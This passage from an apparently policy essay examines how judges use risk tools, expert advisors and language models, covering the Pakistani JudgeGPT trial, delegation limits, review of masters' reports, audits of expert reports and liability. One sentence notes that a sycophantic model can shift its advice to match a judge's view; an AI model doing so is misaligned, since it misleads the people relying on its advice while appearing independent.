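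The example also shows how a warning can make decisions worse. Suppose it makes the judge who chooses at random follow the tool half as often. The judge then accepts wrong advice 20 times instead of 40, but rejects right advice 160 times instead of 120. Correct decisions fall from 740 to 720. The warnings in *Loomis* carry this risk because they don't tell judges which scores to doubt. If the tool is less accurate than the judge, the same warning could help.

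The tool in Dane County did no better than the commissioners, so it is not an example of a good tool that judges ignored. The commissioners' overrides were not reliably correct either. The only cases Ben-Michael and colleagues found where showing the recommendation would help involved people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

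### Pakistan's trial of a language model

A language model can give a judge much more than a score, including research, summaries, arguments and a draft decision. The largest experiment on its effects took place in Pakistan's trial courts, which have severe delays and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and tested it on 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for passages relevant to each question.

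The researchers randomly divided the judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it, with practical assignments. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 received only the general course.

The lectures increased use of the tool. Judges who attended them submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 from judges who had access to it but took only the general course.

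Pakistan's court statistics don't cover individual judges, so speed was compared across districts. In 2024, districts resolved more cases if more of their judges were in the first group to receive the tool and lectures. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Judges with the tool did not report spending more hours on research or administration. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%, but this result did not hold up in the strictest statistical checks.

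This evidence is weaker than the random assignment of judges might suggest, because the comparison covers only one year after the first lectures and judges volunteered for the program. A district's exposure may therefore partly reflect its judges' existing interest in new technology. The researchers reduced this concern by checking that more and less exposed districts had been similar beforehand.

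In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group, who did not have JudgeGPT, described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. The individual comparisons therefore measure the effect of adding a specialized tool and training, and may be weak evidence of what happens when judges use AI for the first time.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments written before and after the training. A GPT model compared pairs of judgments by the same judge, with their order hidden. It rated the later one better in about 59% of pairs from judges with the tool and lectures, compared with 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their combined assessments matched the model's in 70.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. A GPT model may still favor writing produced with help from another GPT model. The comparison also assessed clarity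 and written reasoning, so it could miss factual errors in a well-written judgment.

### Whether judges accept a language model's mistakes

In the trial in Pakistan, nearly 60% of judges' prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the point and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input of their own. The trial's main outcomes did not include how often judges accepted a wrong answer.

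Accepting wrong advice is most dangerous in that last group of requests. If the same share applied to the judges who attended the lectures, each made about 40 such requests. Some judges may have checked the answers carefully or asked only out of curiosity, so the number of requests doesn't show how many decisions they delegated.

The lectures warned judges about invented citations and taught them to check sources, and JudgeGPT linked its answers to the passages it found. Judges who attended used JudgeGPT more for summaries and for improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions. The training steered them away from some of the riskiest uses, but their prompts don't show whether they became better at spotting mistakes. Checking may not be enough, since searching online sometimes made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident in wrong answers.

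Tests of models deciding cases alone suggest what kinds of mistakes judges would need to catch. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Like law students before it, GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and was not influenced by sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant but had influenced the judges.

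Other models have done worse than judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested several on which law governed an accident. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each followed the law in only half of their decisions. GPT-4.1 was right every time when the governing law was a flexible standard and wrong every time when it was a fixed rule. It may have always applied the law of the place where both parties lived.

A judge who had checked GPT-4.1's answers in several cases governed by the standard would have found no mistakes, and might then have trusted it in a case governed by the rule. That judge would have developed automation bias through reasonable experience with the tool. Courts would therefore need to test a model separately on each kind of question, because a model that is accurate overall can still get one type of case wrong every time.

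A court could measure both failures directly by giving judges the same files with a correct memo, a memo containing a planted mistake, or no memo. The group without a memo would show how often judges get the answer right alone. Los Angeles already has suitable material because its judges are testing Learned Hand on motions they have decided. The judges in the experiment would have to be new to those cases. Adding a warning or an explanation to some of the memos would show whether it helps judges reject the bad ones without rejecting the good ones.

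An agreement rate would be even harder to interpret for a language model than for a risk score. The PSA gives the same score whatever the commissioner thinks, but a sycophantic model can change its advice to match the judge's view, so the two could agree often without the judge deferring to the model.

### The comparison with human experts

Judges appear to follow software less often than they follow people. The outcome matched the expert's advice in about 96% of the American cases with a clear match or mismatch, and judges in Rome fully accepted 93% of expert reports. The Dane County commissioners followed the tool in 75.5% of hearings, about the same rate at which Brazilian judges followed neutral technical notes on medical treatment (75.6%).

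The Wisconsin trial also helps interpret the 46-point gap in how often Brazilian judges ruled for the patient after favorable and unfavorable notes. In Dane County, commissioners who saw the tool's recommendation required cash bail in 52% of hearings when the tool recommended it and 11% when it didn't, a gap of about 40 points. When the recommendation was hidden, the gap was still 28 points, because the commissioners and the tool were responding to some of the same facts. Much of the Brazilian gap could have the same cause, but finding out how much would require withholding some notes at random.

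Judges follow human experts more readily than software at least partly because the cases differ. American judges usually appointed an expert when they were stuck, whereas commissioners decide bail routinely. A commissioner has probably formed a view of many defendants before looking at the score, and can see things the tool doesn't measure. Experts also examine the particular case and explain their conclusions, while the PSA applies the same formula to everyone. The field studies of risk assessment tools therefore can't rule out that a judge would follow an AI's engineering report on a collapsed bridge far more readily than a bail score.

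Judges seem to depart from each kind of advisor mostly in one direction. Commissioners who saw the recommendations rejected 48% of those for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond. In Hawaii, judges who overruled the evaluators usually kept patients in the hospital. The directions differ, but in both places judges seem to have needed more convincing to accept one kind of advice than the other.

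The commissioners also had only a single risk score, whereas Hawaii's judges could see when evaluators disagreed. A commissioner therefore has to look elsewhere for a reason to doubt the score, perhaps to a detail as misleading as an out-of-state address.

A tool that judges seldom defer to can affect more people than an expert they almost always follow, if it is used in many more cases. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation changed a net total of about 54 of the 948 decisions, nearly as many as the 58 outcomes that Cecil and Willging collected from judges across the United States.

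## Keeping the decision with the judge: limits on delegation, review and reasons

Judges are supposed to make their own decisions, even if they usually follow an advisor. Courts therefore limit what a judge may delegate, require the judge to review an advisor's work, and expect reasons for the result. They developed these safeguards for human advisors, whom a judge normally appoints openly and whose reports the parties can often challenge. But a judge might consult software without any order or report that anyone else sees.

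### What a judge may not hand over

In 1955 Judge La Buy, a federal trial judge in northern Illinois, had two antitrust cases about shoe repair supplies. In the larger one, 87 repair shop owners accused six manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers of conspiring to fix prices. The plaintiffs expected a six-week trial. The judge said he did not know when he could fit it in, and asked whether the parties would let a special master hear the case. They ignored the question. The next day he sent both cases to a master anyway, to take the evidence and report findings of fact and conclusions of law, and every party objected.

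In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that took cases back from a master. The judge had justified referring them by citing his crowded calendar, their complexity and the time they would take. The Court replied that crowded calendars were so common that accepting this excuse would make references to masters routine. It said that complexity was a reason for an experienced judge to hear a case, and that length did not justify referring it to a master. The judge had also held many hearings and knew the cases better than any substitute could. The Court called the references "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". It would have let a master work out each plaintiff's damages, but only after the judge had decided whether the defendants were liable. Four justices dissented because they thought the parties should have waited for a final judgment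 and then appealed.

The same issue came up in the Microsoft case. In December 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, as special master in the US Justice Department's dispute with the company. The department said Microsoft had broken a 1995 settlement by making computer manufacturers take its browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. Lessig was to hear the evidence and propose findings on the issues.

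Microsoft (1997) objected that the parties should have been able to check candidates for bias before the judge appointed one, and cited Lessig's writings as an example of what they would have found. It later relied on an email that the government had brought to its attention. In the email, Lessig asked a friend at Netscape, which made the rival browser, whether installing Internet Explorer on his Macintosh had affected Netscape's program. He joked about the teasing he expected for installing a competitor's product, and Microsoft argued that the joke equated the company with the devil. The Justice Department's *Supplemental Brief of the United States in Opposition* (1998) replied that Lessig's question had nothing to do with the case, and that his work on the internet was a reason to appoint him. Judge Jackson refused to remove him.

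The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, halted Lessig's work on February 2, 1998 (Microsoft, 1998). In June it ended his role because it found that the judge should not have referred the case to any master, so it did not rule on the bias objection (D.C. Circuit, 1998).

The government had argued that masters often supervise how a party carries out a settlement. The court answered that Lessig would be deciding what the settlement meant, and therefore what Microsoft's rights were. The government also argued that the technology was unusually complex, but the court thought the settlement was in plain English and that the hard part was working out what the parties had intended, as in any contract dispute.

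Finally, the government pointed out that Lessig would only propose findings, which the judge could ignore. The D.C. Circuit gave this little weight because a master's findings are always advisory. Courts usually describe AI tools as assisting the judge, but under this reasoning that description does not settle whether the judge has delegated too much.

The technical advisor in the First Circuit's *Reilly* case had a much smaller role. A Navy doctor's negligence had left a baby with severe brain damage, and the judge had to estimate lost earnings and the cost of care over 70 years. The government offered little evidence on damages. The judge brought in an economist, Arthur Mead, for what he called "freewheeling discussion", much as he might have with a law clerk. He told Mead that if they found anything useful that the briefs had not covered, he would feel obliged to tell the lawyers. They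 had two brief meetings, and the judge awarded about $11 million.

The government suggested on appeal that Mead had really decided the damages. The First Circuit checked the judge's written opinion and found that he had rejected the government's estimate of lost earnings because it lacked an adequate factual and legal basis, not because of any new fact or theory from Mead. Reading the opinion is a useful check, but a judge whom Mead had talked into that view could have written the same passage. The court said that documenting the exchange would have been better practice. It also warned that such appointments should be extremely rare, and that a judge "must not be eager to lighten his load" without very good cause.

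### Applying those limits to AI

Courts often adopt AI to deal with backlogs, the reason for delegating that the Supreme Court rejected in *La Buy*. But judges have long been allowed to use help. *Use of Technical Advisers by Board of Contract Appeals* (1981), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on law, says that government decision makers may have technical advisors analyze evidence and make recommendations. The opinion traces this to a 1936 Supreme Court case, *Morgan v. United States*, which let a decision maker's assistants sift the evidence and prepare summaries. An AI summary of a long file fits that description fairly well.

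The limit in *La Buy* concerns the basic issues in a case, so whether a judge crosses it depends on what they ask the tool to do. After finding a company liable, a judge can have a model add up 87 sets of losses and then check its arithmetic. But a judge who asks the model whether the company is liable, and signs the answer, has done what Judge La Buy did, only less formally. In the Pakistani trial, some prompts were requests for help writing up a point the judge had apparently decided and others were requests for the decision itself, but both kinds can lead to identical rulings.

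The limit on delegation is hard to enforce when a judge delegates to an AI model. Microsoft could challenge Lessig's appointment within days because the judge had signed an order appointing him. A judge who delegates a ruling to a model signs only the ruling, so any check has to come afterwards, from someone who reviews the work or from the reasons the judge gives.

### Review under Rule 53

Rule 53 still lets federal judges use special masters for many tasks. A master can do anything the parties consent to, and can handle matters before or after trial that no available judge can deal with effectively and in time. Without consent, a master can try issues that don't go to a jury only if there are exceptional conditions, or if the case needs an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages.

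Hartman and Krevans describe what happens once the master has finished:

1. The master files the report and serves it on the parties.
2. Any party can object, or ask the judge to adopt or change the report.
3. The judge gives the parties notice and a chance to be heard before acting on it.
4. The judge decides the objections, in most cases de novo, which means afresh and with no presumption that the master was right.

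The parties can agree to a less demanding review of the facts, but they cannot do so for the law.

| What the master decided | How the judge reviews it | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions of law | De novo | Nothing |
| Findings of fact | De novo | The parties can agree that the judge will correct only clear errors. They can agree that the findings are final if they consented to the master, or if the master handled matters before or after trial |
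| Procedural rulings | Only for abuse of discretion | The order appointing the master can set another standard |

Review was weaker at the time of Microsoft's case, when Rule 53 required judges in trials without a jury to accept a master's findings of fact unless those findings were clearly wrong. The D.C. Circuit therefore thought that even an explicit promise of de novo review could not have saved Lessig's appointment.

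The judge still has to review afresh only the parts of a master's report that a party objects to. In one patent case, a company that had not objected to a master's interpretation of the patent lost the right to dispute it later. Relying on objections saves a great deal of time, because the parties know the record and have every reason to find the master's mistakes, but it works only if they see the report.

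It is harder to establish how carefully judges review masters' reports. Hartman and Krevans worry that a judge who appointed a master because the judge lacked technical knowledge may not examine the master's report very closely. Some judges have failed to review reports carefully. The Justice Department cited a 1991 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that rubber-stamping a master's report violated the Constitution.

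The available figures concern appeals. In a 2009 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Kesan and Ball looked at patent cases that had lasted at least 1,000 days. The reversal rate was 3.6% in cases with a special master and 11.7% in those without. This is weak evidence that masters improve decisions, because the study covered only eight appeals in cases with a master, and the difference disappeared when the study included shorter cases. The figures also don't show how often trial judges had changed the masters' reports before an appeal.

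The same study found that patent cases with a master lasted nearly three times as long as those without. Judges probably appoint masters in harder cases, which would explain some of the gap. But arguing a point before the master and then again before the judge also takes time. A judge who misses the first argument may also understand less of the technology at trial.

### A judge's right to reject advice

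English judges have no equivalent of Rule 53 for assessors, but they are free to reject assessors' advice, as *The Ansonia* (1920) established for shipping cases. A judge who knows little about ships may still struggle to explain why two experienced mariners are wrong.

An appeal court can consult different mariners from those who advised the trial judge. In *The Llanelly* (1925, Lloyd's Law Reports), a steam barge and a steamer had collided in a Liverpool dock after the gates opened suddenly. The Court of Appeal sat with a rear admiral and a captain, who gave "diametrically opposite advice" to that of the trial assessors, and it allowed the appeal. The second pair were not necessarily right, and a third pair might have agreed with the first. But without the second pair, the appeal judges would have had only one expert opinion on the seamanship and no obvious reason to doubt it.

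An appeals court that used the same AI model as the trial court would lose this benefit. The model would probably repeat its systematic mistakes, and the judges could take the repetition as confirmation. A different company's model would be a better second advisor, though models from different companies also share many errors.

### Reviewing what a model has summarized

A judge can review a master's report without rereading the whole record because the parties' objections identify the parts in dispute. The parties can't object to an AI summary that only the judge sees, so the judge doesn't have their objections as a guide to what to check.

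*AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings* (Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna, 2024) argues that courts can safely use AI that nobody can explain, provided the judge can compare its output with its input. In many Italian courts, for example, the judge dictates the minutes to speech-recognition software during the hearing. The lawyers and parties see the text on a second screen and can correct it on the spot, so nobody in the room needs to know how the software works.

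A summary meets this condition only partly. If each statement links to a page, the judge can check that the page supports it, but can't tell from the links what the summary left out. Suppose a file has 2,000 pages and the summary omits five important facts, each on a different page. A judge who checks every link and also reads 100 other pages at random has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the missing facts, and would almost certainly not find all five.

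So a judge who relies on the summary alone cannot review the record afresh. The English guidance avoids the problem by telling judges to read the underlying documents themselves. The summary can still help a judge find things in those documents, but it saves much less reading.

Another solution, drawn from the Italian courtrooms, is to show the summary to both sides before the judge relies on it. Each side would look for its own best evidence and complain if it was missing, much as parties object to a master's report. This works best when both sides have lawyers who know the file. A litigant without a lawyer may not notice an omission, so the judge would still need to read the record in those cases.

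### Hendrickx's case for fuller reasons

The ordinary duty to give reasons makes a judge produce an explanation that the losing party can attack on appeal, but it does little to reveal the use of AI. The European Court of Human Rights expects national judges to address the arguments that could decide a case. It does not require them to say where their reasoning came from, so a judge could satisfy the duty with reasons that a model wrote.

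In *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, Hendrickx (2024) gives examples of judges who have used chatbots on matters close to the decision. In Colombia in 2023, a judge asked ChatGPT legal questions in a case about whether the parents of an autistic child were entitled to healthcare benefits. A judge in India asked it for a summary of the case law to help justify denying bail to a man accused of assault and murder. These judges were open about it, so we can infer little from their cases about how many others have used chatbots this way.

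EU law doesn't fill the gap. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation only of decisions made entirely automatically, so it doesn't cover decisions by a judge who only takes advice from an AI. The AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-generated text, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken responsibility for, and a judge could usually claim to have done both.

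Hendrickx therefore proposes a fuller duty to give reasons, drawing on UNESCO's guidelines for courts. Judges would have to say whether they used AI, which version, why, and at what stage of the case. They would disclose their prompts, mark the passages that rest on a model's output, describe how they checked it, and say whether it changed their first assessment of the law. They would also explain how the system works in general and, where necessary, why it gave a particular answer.

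The question of whether the tool changed the judge's mind is the most relevant to delegation and the hardest to answer. Even the researchers in Dane County could detect the risk score's influence only across hundreds of hearings, so an individual commissioner could not have known which decisions would have gone the other way. A judge could give a more reliable answer by writing down a provisional view before opening the model's memo. That takes a few minutes and leaves a record of any change, though the judge still has to be honest about having written the view first.

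Hendrickx raises serious objections to her own proposal. Most judges have no technical training and could not explain how a language model works. Computer scientists' methods for explaining a model's answer are approximations and can be inconsistent. Long technical passages could bury the reasons that matter to the parties. Explanations may not make judges more careful either. In one study she mentions, people assessing an AI-generated summary trusted the AI instead of working through its explanations. She also fears that the duty would shift responsibility for a system's faults from the company that built it to the judge who used it.

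She leaves open whether the fuller duty is worth having. The part of her proposal that has judges report what they asked and what they checked deserves more confidence than the part that has them explain the model's inner workings. Judges can report their own questions and checks truthfully, and the parties can use that information. An account of the model's inner workings would mostly repeat what the vendor had told the court, and the vendor could publish that itself.

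### Reasons only for disagreeing

A court could reduce the work by asking judges to give reasons only when they depart from an advisor's recommendation. Some legal systems already do this with court-ordered expert reports, and judges there seldom depart from the reports.

A simple calculation shows how the extra work could discourage disagreement. Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers, and thinks there is a probability *q* that the tool's answer is wrong. Getting the case right is worth *V* to the judge, measured in hours of work, and writing reasons for a departure takes *c* hours. Departing is worth *qV* − *c* and complying is worth (1 − *q*)*V*, so the judge departs only if

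*q* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*V*)

If *V* is ten hours and writing reasons takes two, the judge departs from the tool only when at least 60% sure that it is wrong. A judge who is 55% sure will follow it. If following the tool also required two hours of reasons, both choices would take the same writing time and the threshold would return to 50%.

Real judges care about more than their time, and many would readily write the extra pages. A higher threshold for overrides could even help when the tool is better than the judge. Having to give reasons might have stopped some of the weaker bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues from overriding the tool. But a court should know that a tool is more accurate than its judges before making it harder to disagree with the tool than to agree. In Dane County the tool was no better than the commissioners, so there would have been little reason for such a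 rule.

If judges must give reasons whether or not they follow the tool, they can easily write a standard sentence saying that they considered the recommendation and agree with it. A more useful rule would require a judge who follows the tool to state the best argument against its answer and explain why that argument fails. The judge would then have to think about the other side, and an appeals court could examine the explanation.

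### The risk of driving AI use out of sight

Hendrickx lists the added workload as one of the most important drawbacks of her proposal, since it could cancel out the time that AI saves. If a tool cuts the work on a motion from five hours to three, but the judge then spends an hour and a half checking the output and half an hour describing the checks, the tool has saved no time. The judge may still be right to keep the checks, because a tool that saves time only when its output goes unchecked doesn't really save time. The half hour of description is easier to question, particularly for a routine motion.

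A heavy duty to explain AI use could also discourage judges from admitting to it. A judge who describes using AI in detail gives the losing party something to attack. Hendrickx notes that in Brazil and Mexico, where judges must meet a stricter standard of reasoning, parties often appeal over the reasoning alone. A judge who uses a chatbot on a personal phone and says nothing avoids such appeals and is unlikely to be found out. Judges who complied with the duty would therefore face more appeals than those who did not.

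One alternative Hendrickx discusses is to keep records that make the process reviewable instead of asking for a full explanation each time. A court's own tool could automatically save its version, the prompts, the documents and the answers, which would cover several items on her list and take none of the judge's time. The judge would add their own reasons only when the tool had addressed a question the parties dispute. Someone who later suspected that the judge had delegated the decision could check whether the ruling followed the memo, and whether the judge had asked for a decision or for help writing one up.

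Automatic records cover only the tools that the court controls. If the official tool is slow or awkward and a public chatbot is quick, some judges will use the chatbot, and the court will have no record of those requests, which are the ones it most needs to see.

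## Checking quality and answering for errors

A court usually learns of a neutral advisor's mistake only if a party notices it and persuades the judge. Many mistakes take a specialist to spot, and the losing party may not have one. Finding out how common mistakes are requires reading many reports that experts have already given to courts. Researchers in England and Germany did this with psychologists' reports to family courts on matters such as where a child should live.

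### Two audits of psychologists' reports

*Evaluating Expert Witness Psychological Reports* (Ireland, 2012) describes an English audit in which four raters assessed 126 reports from three courts against the contents that English court rules require and against American criteria for admitting scientific evidence. They rated two-thirds of the reports poor or very poor. Going by the CVs in the files, a fifth of the psychologists were unqualified, and only about a tenth still had a clinical practice outside their expert witness work.

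The Family Justice Council, an advisory body that had paid for part of the study, declined to publish it. In a letter reproduced on a barrister's blog (Pink Tape's *FJC Distances Itself from Experts Report*, 2012), the council said that all four of its reviewers had wanted changes and that the study should go through peer review at a journal. The figure on qualifications is the most doubtful. The barrister noted that lawyers often circulate an expert's full CV before the appointment but leave it out of the court file, so the raters may have assumed that experts lacked qualifications when only their CVs were missing. The New Law Journal (2012) noted that the study acknowledged it could not tell whether its findings were representative.

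Other psychologists complained to the profession's regulator, which brought disciplinary charges against Ireland. The Transparency Project, a group that explains family courts to the public, published the charges. Several alleged flaws in method, including that the raters came from a narrow professional background, that their ratings were not adequately blind, and that they had devised the quality scale themselves without independent testing. In 2016 a panel found that Ireland had no case to answer on all but one allegation and then rejected that one too, the Law Gazette reported. The decision cleared Ireland of misconduct but did not establish that the scale was sound.

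The German audit is more informative because its sample and criteria are clearer. Salewski and Stürmer (2014), in *Qualitätsmerkmale in der familienrechtspsychologischen Begutachtung*, examined 116 reports from 2010 and 2011, nearly all the full psychological reports that four local courts received in those years. Two trained raters read each report separately and then resolved their disagreements. The criteria came from professional guidelines. For example, an expert asked about visiting arrangements should turn the court's request into questions psychology can answer, such as how attached the child is to each parent, and then choose methods that fit those questions.

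| Essential requirement | Reports that met it |
|---|---|
| Justifies the overall approach in theory and method | 27.6% |
| Sets out psychological questions that suitable data can answer | 40.5% |
| Gives scientific reasons for the choice of methods | 7.8% |
| States what would decide the answer to each question | 28.4% |
| Draws conclusions in line with scientific standards | 25.0% |

More than half the reports (54.3%) met none of the five requirements, and only 5% met them all. In 41 reports the expert relied entirely on weak methods, such as unplanned conversations and casual observation, and only two of those reports included a warning to the court that this might limit the findings.

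Critics questioned whether the results were valid and applied to the rest of Germany. The psychologist Rainer Banse replied in *Qualitätssicherung von rechtspsychologischen Sachverständigengutachten durch ein moderiertes Peer-Reviewverfahren* (2017) that at least 40 psychologists had written the reports, and that nobody had given a factual reason to think these four courts unusual. That is a fair answer, but only four of the 38 courts that Salewski and Stürmer approached took part, and they may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured.

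The raters could also judge only what the experts had written down. A poorly explained report may still recommend the right home for a child, and neither audit checked what happened to the children. Salewski and Stürmer argue that an expert who leaves out the reasoning has already failed, because the court cannot follow it. Their own report gives the share of expert reports that did not tie their methods to psychological questions as 85.5% in one place and 80.2% in another, but its counts give 84.5%.

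Reports by psychologists with a specialist certificate in forensic psychology met 2.5 of the five requirements on average, compared with 0.87 for the others. A license to practice psychotherapy made no difference. The gap suggests that courts could get better reports by checking for the right qualification, even if certified psychologists were already better before they earned it.

### Registers, discipline and liability

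The Netherlands has a public register of experts for criminal cases, the NRGD, which opened in 2010. An independent board sets standards for each field, and its assessors read a selection of each applicant's past reports. The board reassesses registered experts, in principle every five years. Under the NRGD's *Standards Forensic Weapon and Ammunition Examination* (2016), a firearms examiner who wants to renew must have reported on at least 20 examinations a year, with a colleague reviewing the work, and spent an average of 40 hours a year on professional development.

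*Evaluatie van het Nederlands Register Gerechtelijk Deskundigen*, De Ridder's official evaluation of the register's first four years, drew on sixty interviews and two surveys. It found that the register kept weak experts out of court. It says the board rejected 13% of applicants in one passage and 20–30% in another. Common reasons for rejection included diagnoses that the evidence did not support and missing or inadequate risk assessments.

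The register did less to improve the advice of the experts it admitted. Court officials had noticed no significant difference in quality since it opened. Judges and prosecutors tended to assume that a registered expert's report would be sound, so they may have checked it less. That assumption is risky because the board can register someone conditionally for up to two years while they work on their weaknesses, and the public register does not show the condition (NRGD's *Maatwerk rondom pensionering Forensische Psychiatrie, Psychologie en Orthopedagogiek*, 2025).

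Checking the reports themselves avoids some of this problem. At StAB, a Dutch body that advises courts on environmental and planning cases, a colleague must review every report, and an outside committee periodically reviews finished ones (European e-Justice Portal's *Find an expert*). Germany audits psychological and medical reports on whether people are fit to drive. According to Banse, a federal agency randomly selects about 0.5% of these reports every two years, with a minimum of 20 from each assessment center. If one in ten of a center's reports were seriously flawed, a random sample of 20 would include at least one flawed report about 88% of the time, even if nobody had complained. Banse warns that family court reports would be harder to audit this way, because the cases are more complex and the experts work for themselves.

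Discipline and lawsuits depend on someone complaining. A formal complaint can get a Dutch expert removed from a register, and a party can sue an expert under contract or tort law. Dutch civil courts supervise only how long an expert takes, not the quality of the work. In Germany, a party who doubts a report can hire another expert to criticize it. Banse says this is often the only way for that party to get the report's flaws heard, though such critics tend to favor whoever pays them.

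Judges have more protection than experts. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, notes that judges have immunity for what they do in court, although they can lose office for misconduct. A litigant harmed by bad advice may therefore be able to sue the expert who gave it but not the judge who followed it.

### Two withdrawn rulings

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Xavier Neals had used ChatGPT, without permission, to research a securities lawsuit. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order. Both rulings went out before the usual review. Among other errors, the rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to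 the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

The litigants found the errors (ABA Journal, *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*). The judges gave their explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to ask what had happened. Judge Neals called the release of the draft "human error" and said his chambers now had a written AI policy and a stricter review process (TribLive). Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him (Legal Insurrection, *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders*, 2025). He also requires staff to attach printed copies of all the cases a draft cites (Particle News, *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards*).

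The printed copies should expose an invented case or a false quotation from a real one, but the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the case file to catch errors the copies would not reveal, such as naming a person who has nothing to do with the lawsuit. Grassley welcomed the changes but objected to the judges' explanations. In a speech on regulating judges' AI use, he said that a lawyer cannot excuse an error-ridden brief by blaming a paralegal, and that the same standard applies to judges (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*).

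Litigants could catch these errors because they knew who was in the case and what those people had said. An AI memo that left out their best evidence would have been much harder to catch, because the resulting order could have looked normal. The obvious errors in these two rulings are therefore little evidence of how often AI leads judges into less obvious ones.

### Who can answer for a model's mistakes

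A court can stop using a faulty version of a model, which protects later litigants much as removing a bad expert does. But nobody can strike a model off a register or shame it into working harder, so any deterrent has to work on people.

| Who made the mistake | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Human expert | Removal from a register, a lawsuit, fewer appointments |
| Judge | A withdrawn or reversed ruling, public criticism, in serious cases removal from office |
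| Supplier of an AI tool | A lost contract, or a claim for damages if the contract or the law allows one |
| Model | Correction, restriction or replacement |

Rules for human experts who use AI leave the responsibility with the expert. In October 2025 the Dutch register added AI to its code of conduct (NRGD, 2025). Experts must check everything a model produces, say in the report which parts they used it for, name the tool and state whether anyone has validated it. Other experts can ask for the prompts. In England, The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also says experts remain responsible for their work, and advises them to record why they used AI and why they chose a particular tool.

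Judges could accept similar duties, but making them personally liable might backfire. Popotas fears that the threat of liability would push judges to follow the AI's recommendation because that would feel safer than departing from it. This fear is plausible given Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail decisions, which is that judges expect less blame when they follow official advice. A judge also cannot repair the model or find out how it performs in other courtrooms.

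It makes more sense for each party to answer for what it can control. Judges can check a quotation against the file and should answer for it if they don't. The court chose the tool, so it should answer for testing it and keeping records. The supplier should answer for faults in the tool and for warning every court that uses it. Popotas thinks some form of joint liability may be appropriate, as long as it doesn't put pressure on how judges decide.

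### Testing before use and repair afterwards

A court that tests a model on closed cases needs a large sample to catch rare faults. If a fault affects one file in 1,000, a test on 300 files has about a 26% chance of including an affected file, and a test on 3,000 files has a 95% chance.

Someone still has to recognize the fault. The old rulings are an imperfect standard because some of them are wrong. A model's training data may also include published rulings, so it could do well by repeating them. Recent or unpublished files make a better test. The court could also use the German audit's method and have two specialists separately grade a sample of the model's memos against written criteria.

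Logs let a court repair some of the damage from a fault it finds later. Suppose a court learns in June that its tool has been misreading a rule on filing deadlines since January. With complete logs, staff could list every case in which the tool applied that rule, rerun those files on a corrected version and tell the parties wherever the answer changed. They would also need to rerun the faulty version several times, because a model's answers can also vary by chance.

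Salewski and Stürmer found 41 reports that rested on weak methods, but they could not check whether the experts' recommendations were wrong. That would have required examining each family again, and the courts had removed every name.

Rerunning old cases can be difficult if the supplier has retired the faulty version, so the contract should require it to keep old versions available. A corrected memo does not reopen a judgment, so the court would also need a rule on how long parties have to ask for a new decision. Otherwise, it would be telling people about mistakes they could no longer do anything about.

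### One mistake in a thousand cases

A shared model can be as accurate as a group of separate experts and still do more harm when it fails. Suppose 1,000 cases in different courts depend on the same technical question, and any advisor has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If each court appoints its own expert and the experts err independently, about 50 cases go wrong. If all the courts use one model that always gives the same answer, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that no case goes wrong and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

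Suppose that the losing party appeals a fifth of the wrongly decided cases, and that the appeal court follows its own advisor. The last two columns show what happens if the shared model is wrong.

| | Separate experts, new expert on appeal | Shared model, new expert on appeal | Shared model, same model on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at trial | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 10 | 200 | 200 |
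| Corrected on appeal | 9 or 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Still wrong | About 40 | 810 | 1,000 |

Real appeal judges also hear the parties' arguments, so they would probably catch some of the errors even if they used the same model.

When a model repeats an error across cases, more people have a chance to notice it. If each affected litigant independently had a 1% chance of exposing the error, the chance that someone would expose it would be 1% if it affected only one case, about 50% if it affected 69, and nearly 100% if it affected a thousand. But these chances depend on the parties seeing the advice. If judges keep the model's memos to themselves, a thousand litigants may be no more likely than one to find the error.

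### Moving oversight from the judge to an institution

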